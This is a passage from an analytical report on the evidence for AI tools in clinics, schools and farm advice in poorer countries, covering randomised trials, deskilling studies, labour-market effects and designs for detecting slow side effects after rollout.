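The tool did improve what officers wrote down. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The model cost four cents a patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

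These were well-run urban clinics with regular audits, so the tool might help more in worse-run clinics, or fail there for lack of computers. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and two weeks is too short to show slow ones, such as officers losing skills. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at the health charity PATH, is already working to introduce the tool worldwide, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

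### Tutoring by chatbot

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* describes a randomised trial of after-school English lessons in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils at nine state schools in Benin City could volunteer. About half (52%) did, and researchers chose participants from among them at random. The participants attended twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in computer labs, where teachers guided them as they worked with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4.

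Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of the volunteers who were not chosen, a gain that would move an average pupil ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. The Decoder reports that participants also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in school exams months later. The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of eighteen extra hours of supervised English, and it covered only pupils keen enough to volunteer.

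A larger trial in Sierra Leone partly avoids both problems, because pupils used the chatbot in their ordinary lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 classrooms took part. Teachers were to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, about twelve hours in total, and 69% of pupils used it. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, but with so few classrooms, the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice that. The trial was also too short to show whether the gain lasted, and Google was testing its own product.

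Google's public announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a blog post, traces such conversions to a World Bank estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a school year. Dividing the gain of 0.258 by these two numbers gives 1.7 and 1.2. The result is so high for twelve hours of lessons mostly because pupils learn so little in a normal year.

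The World Bank combined six earlier studies, including the Nigerian one, and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions. It warns that even this may be too high, because the evidence comes from a few small pilots. In one of the six, pupils in Ghana used a maths tutor called Rori on WhatsApp for eight months. They gained about five points on a 35-question test, compared with two for the comparison group, but a quarter of the study's 637 pupils dropped out. Rori can cost as little as $5 a pupil. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* outlines a proposed trial across Ghana.

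### Farm advice by phone

FarmerChat, an app that answers farmers' questions in their own languages, has grown quickly. The charity Digital Green launched it in India in October 2022. It had over a million users in five countries by February 2026, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), and more than 1.6 million farmers in six countries by June. The Rockefeller Foundation, which helped start the Mexican wheat programme, is one of its backers.

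Digital Green had delivered about eight million answers by June, or roughly five per farmer, so many people probably tried the app only a few times. The charity says that 70% of active users apply its advice within 30 days, but that figure excludes people who stopped using the app. PAEPARD's *AI-powered advisory tool reaching farmers across Kenya* (2026) mentions a study of 450 Kenyan farmers. FarmerChat appears to have no published controlled trial, so nobody knows whether it raises harvests.

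The best evidence for advice by phone comes from a simpler service in the Indian state of Odisha, which began in 2018 and added AI later. A randomised evaluation in 2025 found better farming practices, larger harvests and fewer severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service now reaches more than seven million farmers at about 15 cents each per year, compared with $30 to $35 for visits by an adviser. This supports cheap phone advice in general, but whether a chatbot improves on it is still unknown.

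Users of another chatbot, Virtual Agronomist, harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not use it. But farmers who sign up may already be better managers, or have more money for fertiliser. Mistakes are also more dangerous in farming advice than in an English lesson, because a wrong pesticide dose could poison someone. And advice can do little where prices encourage farmers to ignore it. Punjab's farmers, for example, apply too much nitrogen partly because urea is so cheap.

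### The sceptics' case

Much of the best evidence for caution comes from the World Bank itself. Few of the thousands of AI pilots have been properly tested. Researchers who screened more than 280,000 papers for the Bank's report found nearly 10,000 on AI health tools. Only 57 reported tests of a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in poor settings, and only 17 of those measured its effect on health, quality or cost.

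A tool that works in one place can fail in another. An AI system in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income countries in a Bank survey said weak support for local languages was holding back their use of AI.

The accuracy of phone-based targeting of cash aid can vary widely between countries. During the pandemic, Togo used phone records and satellite images to find its poorest people, and missed fewer of them than if it had chosen recipients by district. In a test in Bangladesh, phone records identified only 32% of poor households, while a conventional survey of belongings identified 52% and random selection would have found 21%.

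Sceptics also worry that AI will take money from clinics and teachers. The tools cost a few cents per patient, but the computers, connections and training cost more, and nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, so prices could rise once clinics depend on the tools. Results on cost differ even for the same task. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists in Maharashtra, but adding such software to a symptom check in Nigerian screening camps found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

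Finding more illness helps only if a clinic can treat it. AI could even worsen staff shortages if it makes radiology or teaching less attractive careers. The Center for Global Development's *Fixer or Shaper?* adds that AI may solve practical problems in health aid without changing who decides where the money goes.

The sceptics are right that the evidence is thin, but that is a better reason to test AI than to refuse it. The Bank's advice is more cautious than its urgent language suggests. To extend services, Gill recommends using predictive AI in government back offices instead of generative AI at the point of service. Yet AI Consult, the tutoring chatbots and FarmerChat all use generative AI at the point of service.

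### What a year's delay would cost at Penda

Korom and colleagues give figures from which one can build a cost-of-delay claim. They estimate that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda, and that it prevents one such error in every 13.9 visits. The two figures imply about 400,000 visits a year, which fits Penda's count of over 1,000 a day:

treatment errors avoided a year = 400,000 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 29,000

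A supporter could therefore say that a year's delay means 29,000 more treatment errors. But an error in the notes may do no harm, so the next step uses the randomised trial's estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

| Yearly figure for Penda | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 400,000 | Implied by published totals |
| Visits with a treatment error avoided | 29,000 | Measured in the first study, then assumed for every visit |
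| Treatment failures avoided | 2,000 (from 5,200 avoided to 400 added) | Trial estimate, then assumed for every visit |
| Deaths avoided | Unknown | Six deaths in the whole trial, too few to compare |

The estimated harm from delay thus falls from 29,000 errors to about 2,000 treatment failures, and it could be zero. Both figures also assume that the tool works equally well all year. Extending them to all of Kenya would require assuming that it also works in clinics without Penda's electronic records and training. The estimate of harm from delaying the Green Revolution was uncertain too, but it drew on half a century of harvests.

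The same numbers can be used to estimate the harm done by caution. If the tool really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, it could have prevented about 23 among the 4,654 patients in the trial's comparison group. Mateen told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. At that rate, if half of them were in the comparison group, that group would have about 350 avoidable failures, while the other half would get the tool at once. Penda's clinics would need more than three years to enrol that many people at the trial's pace, but ten similar networks could do it in about four months.

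## Slow side effects of AI and how they could be detected

The trials of AI in Kenyan clinics and West African schools followed people for less than a year, so they could not detect a harm that takes five years to appear. The Green Revolution's most persistent harms came from depleting a stock, above all groundwater. Skills and knowledge are also stocks, which grow with training and practice and shrink when people stop practising or experienced staff retire without successors. An AI tool that reduced how much people practise could therefore cause harm that builds up over time.

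### Doctors' unaided skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a flexible camera. Some growths there, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find them in more patients prevent more cancers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used it performed without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

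*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | Without it, after using it |
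|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed time to see patients from the waiting list. They did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before introducing the software and 1,382 in the three months after. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who thinks the extra work may explain the drop. The study had no data on how long each examination took, so it cannot show whether the doctors were hurrying. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient did not change.

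The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after the software was removed than before it was introduced, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were an estimated 31% lower. A fall that large is therefore unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The evidence on less experienced doctors is limited, because three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The results may also differ because the Polish doctors relaxed on days without the software, since they had it on other days, while the Norwegians knew it was gone, but nobody has tested this explanation.

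If the Polish result is real, it also means that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors have become worse at working without the software, a trial comparing days with and without it will make the software look better than it is. In their data, doctors using the software found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived.

Evidence from experienced specialists is a poor guide to clinics in poorer countries, where many staff have short training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught them, and "mis-skilling", in which they learn from the AI's mistakes. Never-skilling seems the greater risk for a Kenyan clinical officer a year out of training, but this is conjecture. Agweyu and colleagues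 could have learned more by also testing how the 52 officers who had the tool handled cases without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning up to August 2026 and found no eligible study from Latin America.

### What pupils learn

The clearest experiment on learning took place in Turkey, a middle-income country. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave secondary-school pupils one of two chatbots based on GPT-4 while they practised maths. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, including a comparison group with only the usual materials. The first chatbot, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, raised pupils' grades on practice problems by 48%, but after losing access they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The second used input from teachers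 and gave hints instead of answers. It raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

Other experiments suggest the same explanation, that pupils lose out when they ask for answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had US adults solve fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the larger of two such experiments, people who had lost the AI solved 71% of those problems, and the comparison group solved 77%. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. All the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted quick answers may have differed in other ways. A drop seen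 right after 15 minutes of work could also disappear by the next day.

Access to AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a supervised experiment at a US college in which students who studied a new topic with AI did better on an unaided test, and still somewhat better a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

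The best evidence of a slow effect comes from records that a company already kept. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of data from ALEKS, an American maths platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but graph problems on ALEKS require them to move points on the screen, so the paper compares the two kinds of problem before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Time spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems. After eleven quarters, the relative drop was 27% among college students, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

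On supervised college placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2 to 44%. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% did. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test. Changes in the syllabus or the mix of students are unlikely to have raised one result while lowering the other. The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and the data on study time and test answers came from different students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

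The age pattern suggests that the risk depends on pupils working alone with a chatbot. Teachers guided the lessons in Nigeria, so pupils there were less likely to work that way. The risk may grow as more pupils in poorer countries get their own phones, but nobody has yet measured this over several years.

### First jobs

A firm that stops hiring beginners loses little at first but may run short of experienced staff ten years later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no general loss of jobs, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

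The gap among young workers has grown by about half a percentage point a month, according to Fortune (2026), and it remained when Brynjolfsson left out the technology industry. AI is a plausible cause, but interest rates or earlier over-hiring may also have affected the exposed occupations differently. A later shortage of experienced staff is conjecture, because young people may gain experience in other work.

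The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries and 14.2% in rich ones (TechCentral.ie, 2026). South Asia's outsourcing industry may be an early exception. A World Bank presentation (2026) links the industry's rapid adoption of AI to a surge in exports and to job losses among younger workers with fairly high skills. A study of 135 countries by the Bank and the International Labour Organization found that people in jobs open to automation are often already online, even in poor countries. Disruption may therefore arrive before productivity gains, according to eTrade for all's summary of the study.

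### Suppliers, languages and water

The remaining possible side effects are mostly conjecture. Reliance on foreign suppliers is easy to show. High-income countries host 87% of notable AI models and attract 91% of AI venture capital, according to World Bank figures in BusinessDay. Whether this reliance does harm depends on what the suppliers later do. India's reliance on American wheat mattered much more once President Johnson began releasing shipments a month at a time. A clinic whose records and routines depend on one company's model could similarly have to choose between paying a higher price and going without. The cost of switching would probably rise each year, but nobody has tracked it in clinics or schools in poorer countries. The World Bank's chief economist recommends small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions, which would reduce this risk.

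Local languages and knowledge could decline if people stopped using them. Farmers know a lot about their soils, seeds and pests that no one has written down, and a chatbot trained mostly on text from rich countries has little of this knowledge. If farmers asked the chatbot instead of their neighbours, some of it might die with the people who hold it. The opposite could also happen, because a chatbot that answers in a farmer's own language gives that language a new use. Asking farmers the same questions about local varieties every few years could show which is happening.

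Data centres can draw on a physical stock, water. A large one that cools its machines by evaporation might lose a million cubic metres a year, about as much as 125 to 180 hectares of Punjab's rice, which evaporates 56 to 80 centimetres a season. Punjab grows more than three million hectares of rice, so a data centre there would make no visible difference, but one could matter to a town that depends on a small aquifer. Existing observation wells could show the loss. Heavy electricity use would show up sooner, in bills and power cuts. Using an AI tool does not require a data centre in the same country, so many poorer countries could avoid both problems or leave them to others.

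### Why slow harms go unnoticed

A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma is told the results are good. If cancer develops years later, nobody is likely to connect it with the AI software being switched off that day. Farm workers poisoned by insecticide at least felt ill, and local registers recorded their deaths, where a researcher later found the pattern.

The usual measurements can also miss the damage, because people take them while the tool is in use. On ALEKS, unsupervised answers improved while supervised ones got worse, so a college that looked only at unsupervised tests would have seen progress. Similarly, the standard soil test at Ludhiana showed steady potassium while the reserve in the clay ran down.

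Researchers have also done few studies that could detect harm. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed research on AI in schools in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Software screened the papers first in the latest round, so it may have missed some. Most of the new studies involved students beyond school age, and the follow-ups that found lasting gains took place between three days and a week after the lesson. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI produces long-term gains. The same evidence cannot show whether AI causes long-term losses.

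Comparison groups also disappear as a technology spreads. A country can compare clinics with and without an AI tool only while some clinics still lack it.

### How long a slow decline takes to find

Suppose that nurses' scores on an unaided test fall by 0.3 points a year. The scores also vary by about 2 points from year to year for unrelated reasons, such as a harder test. Researchers commonly accept a trend when it is at least twice its standard error, which measures how much chance could shift it. For n yearly readings:

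standard error of the trend = yearly variation ÷ √(n × (n² − 1) ÷ 12)

With twelve annual readings, the standard error of the trend is 0.167, and a decline of 0.3 points a year is only 1.8 times as large. With thirteen readings, the standard error is 0.148, and the decline is just over twice as large. By the thirteenth reading, twelve years after the first, scores have already fallen by 3.6 points.

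A comparison group takes the same tests but does not use the tool. A hard test lowers both groups' scores, so the gap between them varies less than the scores do. If the gap varies by only 0.5 points from year to year, the estimated trend is 1.9 times its standard error after five readings and 2.5 times after six. Six readings are therefore enough to detect the trend, and the loss by then is 1.5 points.

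These numbers are slightly optimistic. Real readings vary, so thirteen would reveal a true decline only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the nurses would need seventeen readings without a comparison group or seven with one. Without a comparison group, testing every three months would cut the twelve years to eight if the variation in each test were unrelated to the variation in the one before.

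Rismanchian and colleagues had quarterly data and a built-in comparison in the graph problems, which helps explain how they detected a change of a few per cent a quarter. The American payroll records have the same advantages. Such data are scarcer in poorer countries. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses a database of 28 million job advertisements from 2020 to 2025, but advertisements miss most informal work.

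### Monitoring in 2026

Post-deployment monitoring, which measures a technology's effects once people are using it, already exists for AI in several forms. The public AI Incident Database and a similar OECD monitor collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. They can record a case of a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice, but not a slow loss of skill, because such a loss does not happen on a particular date or to a single victim.

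Medical device rules in the European Union and the United States require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. These rules cover software that finds growths in the bowel, but the drop in detection in Poland happened while the software was off, and no device had failed. Some software that only advises clinicians is exempt from the American rules, and many poorer countries have few staff to enforce rules of their own.

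National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly test models for dangerous abilities, like helping with cyberattacks. A health ministry can learn little from these tests about how its nurses will work after five years with a chatbot. Funders' evaluations do study people, but usually briefly. Google's trial in Sierra Leone, for example, lasted eight weeks. A funder deciding whether to expand a project next year has little reason to pay for a test in year five.

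Norway's national colonoscopy register is more useful because it routinely records how often each doctor finds growths with and without AI. Pedersen and colleagues based their trial on it. Few clinics in poorer countries keep such records, though Penda's electronic notes could serve a similar purpose.

### Designs that would find harm sooner

| Design | What it adds | Main weakness | Past example |
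|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline before rollout | A starting point | Impossible to add later | Punjab began registering cancers in 2012, decades after heavy spraying began |
| Staggered rollout | A comparison group | Some people wait for the benefit | Kenya's trial gave the tool to some officers and not others |
| Unaided skill tests | A measure of what people can do alone | Test cases differ from real work | Norway removed the software and kept counting |
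| Trigger for review | A decision agreed in advance | False alarms | Punjab set no depth at which pumping should stop |
| Subsidy that expires | A date for deciding again | Governments can renew it | Punjab's free electricity |

Measuring a baseline is the cheapest and most urgent step in detecting slow side effects, because a ministry that does not test unaided skills before a tool arrives cannot find out later what they were. A few months of records before rollout also give some idea of how much scores vary without the tool.

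A staggered rollout gives better evidence but can deny some patients better care. At a network the size of Penda, with about 400,000 visits a year, keeping half the clinics without AI for five years would mean about 5,000 avoidable treatment failures if the tool prevents five per 1,000 patients, as the Kenyan trial estimated. The true number could be zero. Holding back a tenth of the clinics would cut the estimate to 1,000, but the smaller comparison group would give less precise results. Testing staff on written cases without the tool doesn't affect patients' care, so a ministry could test everyone this way and keep only a small comparison group.

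A trigger set in advance lets a ministry act before the evidence is strong enough to publish in a journal. Suppose the ministry promises a review if nurses fall one point behind the comparison group. With the figures above, a real decline of 0.3 points a year would trigger the review within four years about 85% of the time, and a group with no decline would trigger it about 9% of the time. That false alarm rate is acceptable if it leads to a review rather than an automatic ban. The promise has to be binding, since Punjab's official figures classed most of its blocks as over-exploited for years but didn't require anyone to pump less.

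An expiry date alone is a weak limit on a subsidy, since a government that fears losing votes can renew it. Funders could make renewal depend on tests taken without AI, so that the people who want the money have a reason to run them. Funders have less control over discounts from AI companies, which can end them at any time.

### Where the comparison with the Green Revolution fails

No one has yet shown that a harm from AI builds up over time the way an aquifer's depletion does. The widening gaps in American maths and employment are the closest evidence, but a gap can also widen because more people use AI each month. In that case, each student who relies on AI may lose a similar amount, and the next class could do without it and learn normally. An aquifer's water level, by contrast, keeps falling even if a farmer pumps the same amount every year. To find out whether AI's harms accumulate,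 researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see whether those who use AI longest lose the most.

Software is also much easier to change than a farming system. The Turkish pupils' chatbots used the same model, and instructing one of them to give hints removed most of the harm. A company could make that change for every user in a day, while Punjab has spent forty years trying to move its farmers out of rice. Companies have less control over models that anyone can download and adapt, including some of the small local tools that the World Bank favours.

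Ownership also differs. The international institutes gave their seeds away, so nobody could take them back or profit much from how farmers used them. Private companies own the leading AI models and hold usage records that could reveal a slow harm early, but they have a commercial reason not to look for one or publish it. McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, did let its staff publish results showing that students learned less, though AI chatbots were not its product.

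Even if a tool can be withdrawn, people may no longer be able to manage without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost an automated (non-AI) system they had used for more than ten years. A health ministry that had cut training or staff because of AI would face the same problem in every clinic at once. It might keep a tool it knew was harmful, much as Punjab's farmers kept growing rice because they had no safe alternative. The company could also withdraw the tool for its own reasons, so central control could itself cause harm. Testing staff without the tool would show how well clinics could cope, and regular practice without it would help staff keep more of their skills.
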